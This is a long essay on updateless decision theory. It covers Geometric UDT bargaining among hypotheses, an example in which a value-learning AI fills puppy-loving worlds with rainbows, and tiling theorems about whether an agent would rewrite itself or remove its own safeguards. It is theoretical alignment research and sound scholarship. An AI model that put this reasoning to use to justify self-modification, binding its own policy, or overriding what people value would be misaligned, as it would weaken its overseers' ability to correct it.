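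The critic puts the reply in terms of the *reflection principle*, which tells an agent to defer to the probabilities it would hold if better informed. An agent that obeys this principle can treat a better prior as another observation, so it seems to need no separate procedure for changing its prior. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves a related result, that a move from one prior to any of a set of new probability distributions can be represented as ordinary conditioning in a larger space of possibilities if and only if the move satisfies a generalized reflection principle. The example above meets such a condition, since 1% is the average of 2% and zero.

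But this result is about representing a change of belief, and the agent in the left-hand column has already represented its uncertainty correctly. It knows that B is the right prior but still refuses, because it judges its policy by the old average. An ordinary prior can therefore hold the uncertainty, as the critic says, but the agent may still not act on what it finds, as Demski says.

Demski also argues that an agent can treat a better prior as an observation only if it can consider every form that prior might take. This may be impossible if the better prior is as complex as everything the agent can now represent. He doesn't rely on this argument, because it would leave updateless choice as the ideal for an agent with unlimited computing power.

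It is still unclear what makes a prior correct. Many Bayesians hold that no coin is really fair, because it will land one way or the other and the probability of one half only describes someone's ignorance. On that view, it is hard to see what an agent would learn by learning the correct prior. Demski tentatively answers that a toss is fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that come out close to half heads and half tails, with no other pattern the agent could exploit.

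This standard counts against Lizard World, since nothing in the agent's experience suggests that half of all agents, or even one in a hundred, end up among lizards. But it doesn't support ceasing to pay in the repeated mugging. The being's coin toss may be one of a long series of fair tosses, and seeing how it landed doesn't change that. If so, the correct prior still gives each side a probability of one half in the hundredth week. An agent that had learned this prior would keep paying, while one that followed Eventual Learning would stop at some point.

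## Letting hypotheses bargain over the policy

An agent that averages two candidate priors can learn which one is correct and still refuse the mugger. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* mentions a possible remedy, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. The agent could treat its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and follow the policy they would agree on. This was only a sketch in 2024, but *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turned it into a definite rule.

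### The rule

The rule uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the highest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without one. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on a split, and otherwise the first gets $20 and the second gets nothing. If the second person's share is b, the gains are 80 − b and b. Their product is highest when b is 40, so the first person gets $60 and the second gets $40. As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, the units don't affect which agreement is chosen, so one party can count in dollars and the other in yen.

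Hypotheses can't negotiate, of course. The agent does the whole calculation itself:

1. It splits its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, such as one for each view of what people value.
2. It works out a fallback policy, π_b, which is what an updateful agent would do after each possible observation.
3. It calculates how much each other policy would gain or lose relative to the fallback if a given hypothesis were true, and discards any policy that loses under even one of them.
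4. From the remaining policies, it picks the π with the highest product of gains,

∏ᵢ ( E[U | Hᵢ, π] − E[U | Hᵢ, π_b] ).

In a second version, each gain has the hypothesis's probability as its exponent:

∏ᵢ ( E[U | Hᵢ, π] − E[U | Hᵢ, π_b] )^P(Hᵢ).

The exponents act like votes. A shareholder with three votes would contribute the same factor three times, which is the same as cubing it.

The fallback could be updateful evidential decision theory or Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probabilities and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Under either, a hypothesis gains influence over the agent's actions as evidence for it accumulates. Each hypothesis then does at least as well under the bargain as it would with an agent that learns in the ordinary way.

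### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's main example is an AI that has to learn what people value. Its designers have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies and rainbows, and consider them equally likely. If people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, a universe full of rainbows is worth nothing and one full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. The AI will learn which world it is in within three seconds of starting up.

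The table gives the expected value of its four policies under the original prior. In the first column, each hypothesis values only what happens in the world where it is true. In the second, each gives equal weight to both worlds.

| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |

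In the first column, the best policy is to find out what people value and make it, so an ordinary updateless agent learns there without any special rule. In the second column, always making rainbows is worth ½ × (100 + 100), because if people value rainbows, the rainbows in the other world count as well. An updateless AI will therefore make rainbows everywhere, even after learning that it lives among people who value puppies.

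Diffractor calls hypotheses of the second kind *nosy neighbors*. A utility function can depend on a world other than the one it is scoring because one world can contain facts about another. For example, someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of what the AI would have done in rainbow-world. Mathematics may be enough on its own, since the mathematical truths include adequate descriptions of both worlds. Demski's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Someone who cares about what happens in that game in the abstract, and not just when a computer runs it, has nosy values.

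A hypothesis can also be nosy because of its beliefs. For example, a powerful being in puppy-world might create or destroy puppies depending on what the AI would have done in rainbow-world. The lizards who reward refusing the mugger on Earth have the same effect.

Demski rejects assigning nosy hypotheses a probability of zero because human values may well be nosy. In a 2018 discussion of the problem, one participant thought that such values were irrational and not worth modelling. Another replied that if the inhabitants of some world had decided torture is good, someone considering that world could reasonably hope that they stop.

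How nosy the hypotheses have to be to stop the AI from learning depends on the payoffs. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis gives rainbows in the other world a fraction n of the weight it gives those in its own. Always making rainbows is then worth 50(1 + n), which exceeds the 95 from making what people value only if n is above 0.9. But if a universe of puppies were worth 20 instead of 90, making what people value would be worth only 60, and any n above 0.2 would be enough.

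Now apply the bargaining rule to the fully nosy case. Under the fallback, the AI fills one world with rainbows and the other with puppies, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Suppose another policy fills x more worlds with rainbows, and so x fewer with puppies. The gains are

100x under the rainbow hypothesis,

−90x under the puppy hypothesis.

Unless x is zero, one of these is a loss, so no trade is possible and the AI follows the fallback, making whatever people turn out to value. Making what people *don't* value ties with this policy, because it also fills one world with each. The tie depends on each hypothesis giving the two worlds exactly equal weight. If each gives even slightly more weight to its own world, only the fallback is left.

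### A case with trade

Bargaining changes the policy when each world is better suited to making what is valuable under the other hypothesis. Suppose both hypotheses are still fully nosy. In rainbow-world, the AI can make either rainbows worth 50 or puppies worth 180, and in puppy-world, it can make either rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 90.

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Average at even odds |
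|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 150 | 0 | 75 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 270 | 135 |
| What people value in each (fallback) | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Swapped | 100 | 180 | 140 |

If the AI swaps production, making puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world, both hypotheses get twice as much as under the fallback. The gains are 50 and 90, and their product is 4,500. The rule discards the first two policies because each leaves one hypothesis worse off. It would also reject making both puppies and rainbows in either world, because every such mixture gives a lower product of gains.

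An ordinary updateless agent would also swap here, since 140 is the highest average. The two rules diverge if the value of puppies in puppy-world rises from 90 to 120. Making only puppies is then worth 150 on average and swapping is still worth 140, so the ordinary agent makes only puppies. The bargaining agent still swaps, because swapping gains 50 under one hypothesis and 60 under the other relative to the new fallback.

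The people in rainbow-world might be surprised by this bargain. The AI knows they value rainbows, but it fills their universe with puppies. This is good by their values only if they care about rainbows in a world that isn't theirs. They are in much the same position as someone who pays the counterfactual mugger.

### Honest and fair priors

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies this idea to an agent that makes decisions for several people with different goals, and Demski applies it with hypotheses as the parties.

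*Complete class theorems* connect this idea to expected utility. Roughly, if the agent can randomize among its policies, then for any Pareto-optimal policy there are weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative, for which that policy has the highest value of

Σᵢ wᵢ · E[U | Hᵢ, π].

If the weights add up to 1, they can serve as a prior. Demski had written about these theorems in *Complete Class* (2018), as a link between individual and group decisions. The theorems imply that a bargaining agent still maximizes expected utility under some prior, which may differ from the one it believes.

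Demski calls the prior that the agent believes, and uses to work out the fallback, its *honest* prior. The *fair* prior is the one under which the bargained policy is best. In the example with 120, the honest prior gives each hypothesis one half. Swapping is best only if the rainbow hypothesis has a weight w that satisfies both

100w ≥ 120(1 − w), so that the AI makes rainbows in puppy-world,

180(1 − w) ≥ 50w, so that it makes puppies in rainbow-world.

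Any w between about 55% and 78% meets both conditions. The fair prior therefore gives the rainbow hypothesis more weight than the agent thinks is warranted, because otherwise all the benefit would go to the other hypothesis.

In the nosy case without trade, the fair prior gives rainbows a weight of 9/19, or about 47%. At that weight, an extra universe of rainbows is worth the same as an extra universe of puppies, so the AI has no reason to prefer rainbows everywhere.

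The word "geometric" comes from Garrabrant's work on geometric rationality, which favours multiplying values over adding them. Garrabrant's kind of agent violates independence, a standard axiom of expected utility, because an option it doesn't end up with can change how it ranks the others. Demski considers the connection between that work and his own proposal fairly weak, since his agent satisfies the axioms.

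### What happens to the mugging

The rule doesn't necessarily preserve the gain from counterfactual mugging. Suppose heads and tails are separate hypotheses. An updateful agent keeps its $100 on heads and gets nothing on tails, so the fallback is worth zero under both. A policy of paying gains $1,000 under tails but loses $100 under heads, so the rule discards it and the agent forgoes an expected gain of $450. Demski noted in 2024 that the branch that benefits has nothing to offer the one that pays, so he had to imagine the payment as part of some larger bargain.

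Such bargains are easy to construct. Suppose a second being makes the reverse offer, asking for $100 on tails and paying $1,000 on heads. If the agent pays both beings, it gains $900 whichever way the coin lands, and the rule requires it to pay.

Demski also gave a calculation in which the agent pays only some of the time. The being will make five requests about the same coin toss, each for $100, and would have given the agent $10,000 for each payment if the coin had landed the other way. The agent starts with $500. It maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches, assuming both would get nothing without a bargain.

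| Payments | Wealth in the benefiting branch | Wealth in the paying branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best choice is to pay twice, which fits Demski's doubts about paying forever. But at the original even odds, paying all five times gives an average final wealth of $25,250, while paying twice gives $10,400.

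The implied fair prior is also rather odd. If the agent values every dollar equally, stopping after two payments can be best only if each payment exactly breaks even, which requires the benefiting branch to have a weight of 1/101. The agent then acts as though a fair coin had about a 1% chance of landing favourably, and even so it is indifferent between paying twice and paying any other number of times.

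The result also depends on the fallback of $0. *Geometric UDT* uses the updateful policy as the fallback, and an updateful agent would refuse every request and keep its $500 in both branches. Every payment then leaves the paying branch below its fallback, so the agent never pays. The later rule protects the agent from endless payments, but in this example it also rules out the two worthwhile ones.

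### Where the bargaining breaks down

Because no hypothesis may do worse than it would under the fallback, even a very improbable one can veto a policy. The lizards of Lizard World reward updateful behaviour, which the fallback provides. If Lizard World is a separate hypothesis, an agent that paid the mugger on Earth would lose the lizards' reward there, so the rule forbids paying even if the agent gives Lizard World a probability of one in a trillion. An ordinary updateless agent would ignore the lizards at that probability unless the reward were enormous. In 2024 Demski hoped that bargaining might justify giving little to such "greedy" hypotheses, but with an updateful fallback it can protect them instead.

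Directly opposed hypotheses cause a different problem. Suppose the agent in the first trading example also has a hypothesis on which staples are good and another on which they are equally bad. Swapping puppies and rainbows doesn't affect the number of staples, so its product of gains is

50 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0.

The fallback also has a product of zero, so the rule no longer prefers the swap, even though the swap helps two hypotheses and harms none. Making more staples can't help either, because one hypothesis's gain is the other's loss. When a commenter asked whether a single conflicting pair spoils the whole bargain, Demski agreed that it seems to. An agent might avoid this by leaving out hypotheses that can't gain from any permitted policy, but that wouldn't resolve the harder case, in which *every* hypothesis has an exact opposite.

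In that case no change can help one hypothesis without harming another, so every policy meets the Pareto-optimality requirement. Demski expects this to be common when designers use machine learning, because the set of possible utility functions is then extremely broad. He suggests requiring Pareto-optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes human values. This seems sensible, but someone would have to decide which hypotheses to leave out, presumably by the hypotheses' honest probabilities. Bargaining would then no longer protect an improbable hypothesis that happened to be true.

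Under the unweighted rule, the outcome also depends on how the agent divides its prior. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses can share a surplus of 100, and the agent splits the first into two equally probable versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail. If x is the first hypothesis's gain, the rule now maximizes x · x · (100 − x) instead of x · (100 − x), so the first hypothesis's share rises from 50 to about 67. Under the weighted rule, the share stays at 50 because the duplicates get exponents of ¼ each and the other hypothesis keeps ½.

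Measuring a hypothesis's gains in smaller units doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same amount. This addresses one commenter's worry that the exponents give improbable hypotheses too much weight when the gains are smaller than 1. For the same gain below 1, a less probable hypothesis does get a larger factor, but that doesn't affect the choice of policy.

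The weighted version doesn't help when dividing a hypothesis separates the cases where a policy gains from those where it loses. If a single hypothesis includes both outcomes of the mugger's coin toss, the agent averages over them, finds an expected gain of $450, and pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, it refuses under either version, even though its observations, probabilities and payoffs are the same. Demski says only that the weights make the solution *less* dependent on the division, and he gives no rule for choosing a division.

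Finally, two losses multiply to a positive number. In the first trading example, a policy of making nothing at all loses 50 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other, and

(−50) × (−90) = 4,500,

exactly the same as for the swap. Without the third step, the rule could not distinguish doubling what both hypotheses get from destroying all of it, and an actively harmful policy might score even higher. *Geometric UDT* states the formula without this step, and a commenter pointed out the problem. *unpacking geometric rationality* includes the restriction when it describes Nash bargaining, but its author finds it troubling that a general theory of choice would need one.

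### Whether rainbows everywhere is a mistake

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought the nosy case needed no repair. If neither hypothesis's values depend on which world the AI is in, there is no point in finding out, and the AI should make rainbows everywhere because they take fewer resources. The commenter suspected this conclusion seems wrong because people don't think of their values as an unknown fact with probabilities attached. They want the AI to follow a good process for working out what matters, and designers who wanted that should have built an AI that follows it.

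Demski replied that "50% puppies, 50% rainbows" can mean two things. It might be the best description of what people care about, in which case he agrees that the AI should make rainbows. Or people might have true values that they can't yet state, and the percentages might only express their uncertainty about them. In that case the best outcome is the one that satisfies those values, and Demski thinks his rule comes close to it if the AI learns them well. If people turned out to love puppies, making only rainbows would be a catastrophe that the AI could have avoided.

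The commenter replied that the original conclusion follows again if the true values are nosy, whichever values they are. Demski thought the dispute was about whether to maximize expected utility according to one's explicit estimate or to choose an option known to be better by one's true values, whatever they are.

The second description overstates what bargaining achieves in this example. If people value rainbows in both worlds, rainbows everywhere is worth 200 to them and the bargained policy only 100. If they value puppies, rainbows everywhere is worth 0 and the bargained policy 90. The bargained policy is at least as good as the updateful fallback under either hypothesis, but it is better than rainbows everywhere only if people value puppies. It acts as insurance, because it is worth 5 less on average than rainbows everywhere but guarantees people half of the most they could have had.

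People may still want insurance when they don't trust their own probabilities. Demski mentions *Knightian uncertainty*, in which an agent has no precise probabilities to average with, as another possible justification, though he wasn't arguing for it. An agent that judged each policy by its worst case would prefer the bargained policy, with a minimum of 90, to rainbows everywhere, with a minimum of zero. Someone who thinks the odds are even and cares about both worlds equally has no such reason to give up the 5.

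Another commenter proposed that the AI value only a match between its own actions and what it observes of the people around it, rather than whatever humans turn out to value across all worlds. This would stop the AI from making rainbows for people who love puppies. But if human values are nosy, it would also make the AI ignore part of what people care about, including trades they would welcome.

### Between updateful and updateless

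In March 2026, Demski sketched a more general theory in which an agent divides its prior into hypotheses to represent its *moral uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what it might care about. Possible worlds belong to different hypotheses if they differ in some fact that matters to this question. The agent's policy must be Pareto-optimal with respect to the hypotheses, so it may trade between them but may not simply sacrifice one to another.

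If the agent has no moral uncertainty, all possible worlds belong to one hypothesis. The product then has a single factor, so maximizing it means maximizing expected utility under the prior, as in ordinary updateless decision theory. At the other extreme, every fact is morally relevant and every possible world is its own hypothesis. Demski describes the resulting agent as completely updateful. Other agents lie in between. For example, if an agent refuses to pay the counterfactual mugger because it wants its money in the real world, then how the coin really landed is part of its moral uncertainty.

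This gives the agent a reason to divide its prior one way rather than another. It still has to decide which facts are morally relevant, and this decision determines whether it pays the mugger. The updateful end of the scale, where every possible world is a separate hypothesis, may also not be fully updateful. If two beings make opposite offers, paying both is better than refusing both whichever way the coin lands, so a Pareto-optimal agent would pay even there, while an updateful agent would refuse. Demski acknowledges that the theory is incomplete and he isn't certain of the details.

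Bargaining also doesn't help with possibilities the agent hasn't conceived of. *Geometric UDT* presents itself as an explicit model of some of Macé and colleagues' ideas, but its formula needs a list of hypotheses. If the agent has never thought of No-mega, the product has no factor for it. When the agent does think of No-mega, it has to divide a new prior and work out a new bargain.

Demski's 2026 essay suggests representing this change by making the prior part of the agent's changing state, alongside its current beliefs. The agent would then choose each action by the prior it holds at that point, which he notes would be a form of open-minded updatelessness. Assuming a single fixed prior is an especially serious problem if the agent's concepts change over time, which Demski thinks matters for trust between humans and AIs.

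The suggestion is a single sentence in brackets and doesn't include a rule for moving from one prior to the next. Demski argues elsewhere in the essay that an agent's decisions should serve a shared purpose, and that they conflict if some other set of choices would be better by the standards of all of them. An agent that changes its prior could fail this test if its earlier and later choices each undid something the other was meant to achieve.

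## Whether an open-minded agent would keep itself open-minded

An agent that expects to revise its prior can also decide beforehand not to. It could bind itself now to its present policy and ignore whatever it thinks of later. Macé and colleagues think that an EA-OMU agent, which always follows the best available policy under its revised prior, would want to do this only if at least one of three things were true:

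- staying open-minded takes more computation than following a fixed policy;
- the agent believes that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse;
- others treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently, all else being equal.

They offer this without proof, and their only example is for the third condition.

### Three cases for binding oneself

Computation matters because every new idea requires a new prior and a new search for the best policy. With two actions available at each history, Alice has 8 policies to compare if there are three histories, and over a billion if there are thirty. Suppose she expects new ideas to improve her policy by 2 in one game out of ten, but loses the equivalent of 0.3 a game by rethinking. Her average gain is only 0.2 a game, so she should fix her policy and stop thinking.

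For the second condition, suppose Alice is about to spend a week with people who persuade most visitors to adopt the principle of indifference, which she considers silly. She expects to come home ready to assign a probability of one half to the next strange type of driver she thinks of, and to swerve because of it. By her present standards, she should weld her steering wheel before she leaves. Values can change in the same way. A pacifist who expects army life to make him enjoy fighting might swear an oath before he enlists.

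The third condition could hold because a fixed policy is easier for others to simulate. Suppose a normal predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's, and it can't work out what an open-minded driver would do after having ideas she hasn't had yet. It guesses that there is a 95% chance she would swerve. Its expected loss from daring is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and it loses 1 if it swerves, so it dares. If Alice's revised prior leads her to dare too, they crash. If she had instead been running a one-line program that always dares, the predictor would have understood it and swerved.

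If Alice endorses her revised prior, she accepts some exploitation as a consequence of following it. The prospect of exploitation therefore gives her a reason to bind herself only if she doubts that she will endorse that prior for good reasons, so it isn't a separate item on the list.

### Trusting beliefs the agent doesn't have yet

To weigh these considerations, Alice must estimate, before she has had any new ideas, how often they will improve her policy and how often they will mislead her. The framework of Macé and colleagues cannot represent such estimates.

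Deferring to one's better-informed beliefs, as the reflection principle requires, supplies some of what is missing. If P is the agent's present probability and Q is the later one it trusts, then

P(A | Q(A) = x) = x.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that further thought will lead her to value daring at 1 more than swerving, and a 30% chance that it will lead her to value daring at 4 less. If she trusts those later estimates, binding herself to dare is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 relative to binding herself to swerve. Leaving the choice open is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, because she will dare only if daring then looks better. She can work this out without knowing what further thought will reveal. But if predictors foresee that she has left the choice open, and their response makes her worse off by more than 0.7, she should bind herself.

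The principle applies only to propositions she has already conceived of, because the formula requires A to belong to her awareness state. She can therefore defer about the value of daring but not about the probability of crazy predictors.

It also doesn't settle which later beliefs she should trust. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes a dialogue in which Demski's imaginary critic cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein's argument that an agent will always rate its own beliefs as the most useful ones to have. Demski answers that this holds only when the agent compares its beliefs with alternatives it can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, even if she doesn't know what they are. Demski is right, but Alice needs an independent reason to think that Bob, or her later self, is better informed and not just under someone's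 influence.

An updateless agent has the further difficulty that it must trust its later self about what the prior should have been without acting on what that self knows about the mugger's coin. Once the coin lands heads, the later self is rightly certain of heads, and the reflection principle, as usually stated, doesn't separate that certainty from its judgment about the prior.

The incentive to bind oneself may be weak if revisions are rare. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2012) considers a decision-maker who replaces his model when it fails a statistical test, which violates Bayes' rule. If he seldom does this, he remains approximately dynamically consistent and is vulnerable only to small *Dutch books* (sets of bets that together guarantee a loss). This result is less reassuring if an opponent can decide when the revision happens, as the normal predictor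 does in Chicken.

### What the tiling theorems show

A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. In 2024, Demski pointed out that nobody had proved this for updateless agents. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gave the first such proofs in *Understanding Trust* (2025), and describe them as mathematical sketches. They study tiling partly because a safeguard in an AI system is of little use if the system would rather remove it.

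In this model, the agent has a single prior, and its policy fixes an action for every observation, which includes its memories. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force what the agent does after other observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks identical from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

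The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes only *policy fairness*, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without rewriting. Under policy fairness, the two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

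This holds however bad the prior is. An agent that gives Lizard World a probability of one half expects to gain nothing by changing. That fits poorly with Demski's remark in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent with a broad prior will probably modify itself, because it can see its learning problem as well as he can. If the environment is fair and the agent can compare all its policies, it has no learning problem according to its own prior. A closed-minded agent can therefore be stable, but its stability is not evidence that its prior is good.

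Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. A single calculation settles every decision, so the agent never has to trust a later one. They want a result that respects what they call the *Vingean principle*, that an agent should be able to trust a later decision without predicting what it will be.

They therefore turn to Dai's early version of updateless decision theory, which picks each action separately and so can fail to coordinate with itself. One theorem rules out such failures by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when considered alone. They acknowledge that this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its decisions are good.

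The main theorem has more detailed assumptions. Let o be the observation at which the agent could rewrite itself, and o′ the one at which the rewrite takes effect.

- *Limited self-modification*: each self-modifying action changes what the agent does at exactly one other observation, and can't force further self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: rewriting oneself at o to do b at o′ is worth the same as pretending to rewrite at o and doing b at o′ anyway.
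- *Faith in joint argmax*: if the agent supposes only that it will do its part of the best pair of actions at o′, without knowing what that is, it expects at least as much as the best pair would give.
- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the action at o′ that looks best alone is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, though it needn't know which action that is.

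The proof links these in a chain. Write â for pretending to rewrite.

Rewriting itself at o gives the agent no more expected utility than the best action at o. The expected utility of rewriting, E[U | rewrite at o], equals E[U | â at o, b at o′]. This is at most the value of the best pair of actions at o and o′, which is at most the value of the best action at o, given that the agent does its part of the best pair at o′. That value equals the value of the best action at o.

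The first step uses fine-grained fairness, and the second holds because no pair is better than the best pair. The third uses faith in joint argmax. The last uses the remaining two assumptions about choice, since an agent that already knows it will do what is best learns nothing from being told so. Throughout, the action at o is one that doesn't modify the agent. Modifying itself is therefore never strictly better for the agent than staying as it is.

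Suppose Alice knows about both types of predictor, assigns a 2% probability to the crazy type, and can weld her steering wheel before the game. Welding is worth −0.2, and so is pretending to weld and then answering a dare with a dare. She knows that she will choose the best response when the time comes, so she doesn't need to weld the wheel.

Demski and colleagues single out faith in joint argmax as too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem also rules out only a *strict* preference for rewriting. If rewriting and not rewriting are equally good, a small saving in computation would make the agent prefer rewriting, which is the first of the three conditions for closing one's mind.

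### When the agent's awareness can grow

Every expectation in the theorem uses the same prior, but an open-minded agent will choose its later actions using a prior it doesn't have yet. It therefore won't do what is best by its present prior, so knowledge of decision procedure fails. Faith in joint argmax and action coordination can fail for the same reason.

Before Alice has thought of crazy predictors, always daring is worth 0 by her prior. If someone then tells her that a dare would change her prior and make her swerve, and that the predictor knows this, staying open-minded is worth −1 to her. Welding the steering wheel so that she can't swerve would therefore gain her 1. She will leave the wheel alone only if she trusts the later prior more than her current one, and none of the assumptions implies that she does.

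The theorem about limited self-modification doesn't help either, because it doesn't cover becoming closed-minded, the change that matters most here. Alice would have to make many changes at once, fixing her actions at every history in which something new has occurred to her, and she can't describe those histories. The simpler theorem allows sweeping changes, but only for an agent that can compare complete policies, including what they prescribe at those histories.

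### Agents that are still thinking

The theorems also assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski and colleagues would like to replace this assumption with a version of logical induction, a method published by Scott Garrabrant and others in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them with further computation. The agent assigns probabilities to more claims as it thinks, which is the closest their work comes to growing awareness. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues accept that it is questionable to commit to whatever policy looks best under such a prior.

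They hope for a prior under which the agent acts as if it had updated whenever that benefits it. In their example, a mugger lets the agent watch some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then tosses it again, asking for $10 on heads and offering $100 on tails. If the mugger considers only what the agent would have done after *those* practice tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If the mugger instead averages over every run of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and pay. An updateless agent with this prior follows the best policy in both cases and has no need to rewrite itself.

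Extending this to computation is harder. A policy would have to specify an action for every complete state of belief the agent might reach, and a sentence describing such a state is far longer than any sentence the agent currently assigns a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way around this problem in unpublished work. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a tiling theorem will follow with some further conditions, but they have not proved one.

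A mathematics PhD student who goes by Ed has posted a later attempt, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, on a personal website. It shows no sign of peer review, so its theorems are best treated as claims. The first is that if faith in joint argmax holds only to within some error ε, the agent prefers rewriting by at most ε, because the error doesn't grow as it passes through the chain. Ed then argues that if the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and learns from the results what each pair of actions is worth, the average advantage of rewriting tends to zero. This requires either restrictions on how the two choices interact or a commitment to keep trying every pair of actions, though less and less often.

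Even if the proofs are sound, an average that tends to zero allows occasional strong temptations, and an agent needs to give in only once to make a change it can't undo. The method also assumes a fixed, finite list of actions whose values don't change. Repeated trials can correct a bad estimate of a listed action's value, but they can't add actions the agent never thought of.

### Correlations that only the later decision has

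An agent may have a reason to rewrite itself even if it completely trusts its later judgement. Two agents that reason alike will probably choose alike, so one agent's choice is evidence about the other's. But the later decision that a rewrite would replace may be correlated with things that the decision to rewrite isn't.

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden describes a case in which Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. They can each choose a successor that never pays or one that is updateless and evidential. Alice and Bob are nearly certain that two updateless successors would act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose the updateless one, and that her own choice is no evidence about what Bob or either successor will do.

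An updateless successor would pay. It values paying at ½ × $10 − $1 = $4 and refusing at $0, because if it refused, Bob's updateless successor would almost certainly refuse too. But Alice expects an average of $5 from Bob's side whichever successor she picks. She therefore expects to end up with $4 if she picks the updateless successor and $5 if she picks the one that never pays, so she picks the one that never pays. Alice is an ordinary evidential agent here, but Finnveden thinks the argument also applies to a parent that is itself updateless.

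When the argument came up in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, so it is more useful to ask when a theory tiles. One can exclude this case by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. He thought this assumption was in the spirit of updatelessness, since the environment should respond to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it.

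Fine-grained fairness plays this part in the 2025 theorem, and Alice's case violates it. Forcing her successor to refuse is worth $5 to her, but if she leaves an updateless successor free and it refuses, she expects nothing, because its refusal is evidence that Bob's successor refuses too.

Finnveden agreed that the assumption would defeat the example but doubted that it usually holds. A person deciding what to program into an early AI probably decides much as other people do. If that AI faces the same decision a thousand years later with a computer the size of Jupiter, its choice probably correlates with those of other superintelligences. Demski accepted that the theory may need generalizing. He regards such theorems as sanity checks, and would count it as a success if an updateless agent chose a sensible successor even where the assumptions fail.

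Open-mindedness makes the assumption harder to defend. As Alice's ideas and principles change, her later decisions resemble her current one less and are more likely to be correlated with different people's decisions. This gives her a reason to bind herself that is unrelated to computing resources or corrupted beliefs. This reason falls under the third condition of Macé and colleagues only if a correlation counts as a response from the environment.

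Finnveden's example assumes that nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice, so the result doesn't carry over directly to chicken and counterfactual mugging, which both depend on prediction. Finnveden notes that an updateless successor would do much better if each side could see what the other had deployed, and also argues that the parent would want its successor to keep gathering evidence about which agents had some influence over the *parent's* decision, and to help those agents.

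### Commitments for foreseen situations

Another response is to drop the requirement that an agent never want to change its decision theory. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, suggests starting with an evidential agent that learns in the ordinary way and letting it adopt commitments as it recognizes their value. The agent would then make itself updateless in preparation for situations it expects. Wyeth thinks such an agent should succeed at problems involving predictors to the extent that it anticipated them, and that this is arguably all one can reasonably ask.

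An agent has no commitment to keep in a situation it did not foresee. The follow-up essay, *Pitfalls of building UDT agents*, describes a predictor who tosses a fair coin, offers the agent $10 on tails, and pays $1,000 on heads only if the agent would have turned down the $10. An agent that hears of the offer before the toss should commit to refusing the $10, because refusing is worth $500 on average and accepting is worth $5. If the agent hears of the offer only after learning that the coin landed tails, Wyeth thinks its best option seems to be to take the $10, though he calls the question subtle and his intuitions vary with the circumstances.

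An EA-OMU agent would turn down the $10 in both cases, because it asks what it should have committed to if it had thought of the offer at time 0. It can therefore profit from bargains it never foresaw, provided the predictor foresees that it will act this way. Wyeth's agent misses those bargains, but it also never makes sacrifices for possibilities that occurred to it only after it knew they were false.

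How much Wyeth's agent learns depends on when it starts to commit. If it can rewrite itself as soon as it is created, it may bind itself while it knows almost nothing, and then have the same problem as an updateless agent with a bad prior. Wyeth compares this to giving a newborn a screwdriver to modify itself with. He also concedes that evidential decision theory doesn't tile, so the agent might make a series of increasingly obscure changes to itself and end up with a policy nobody understands.

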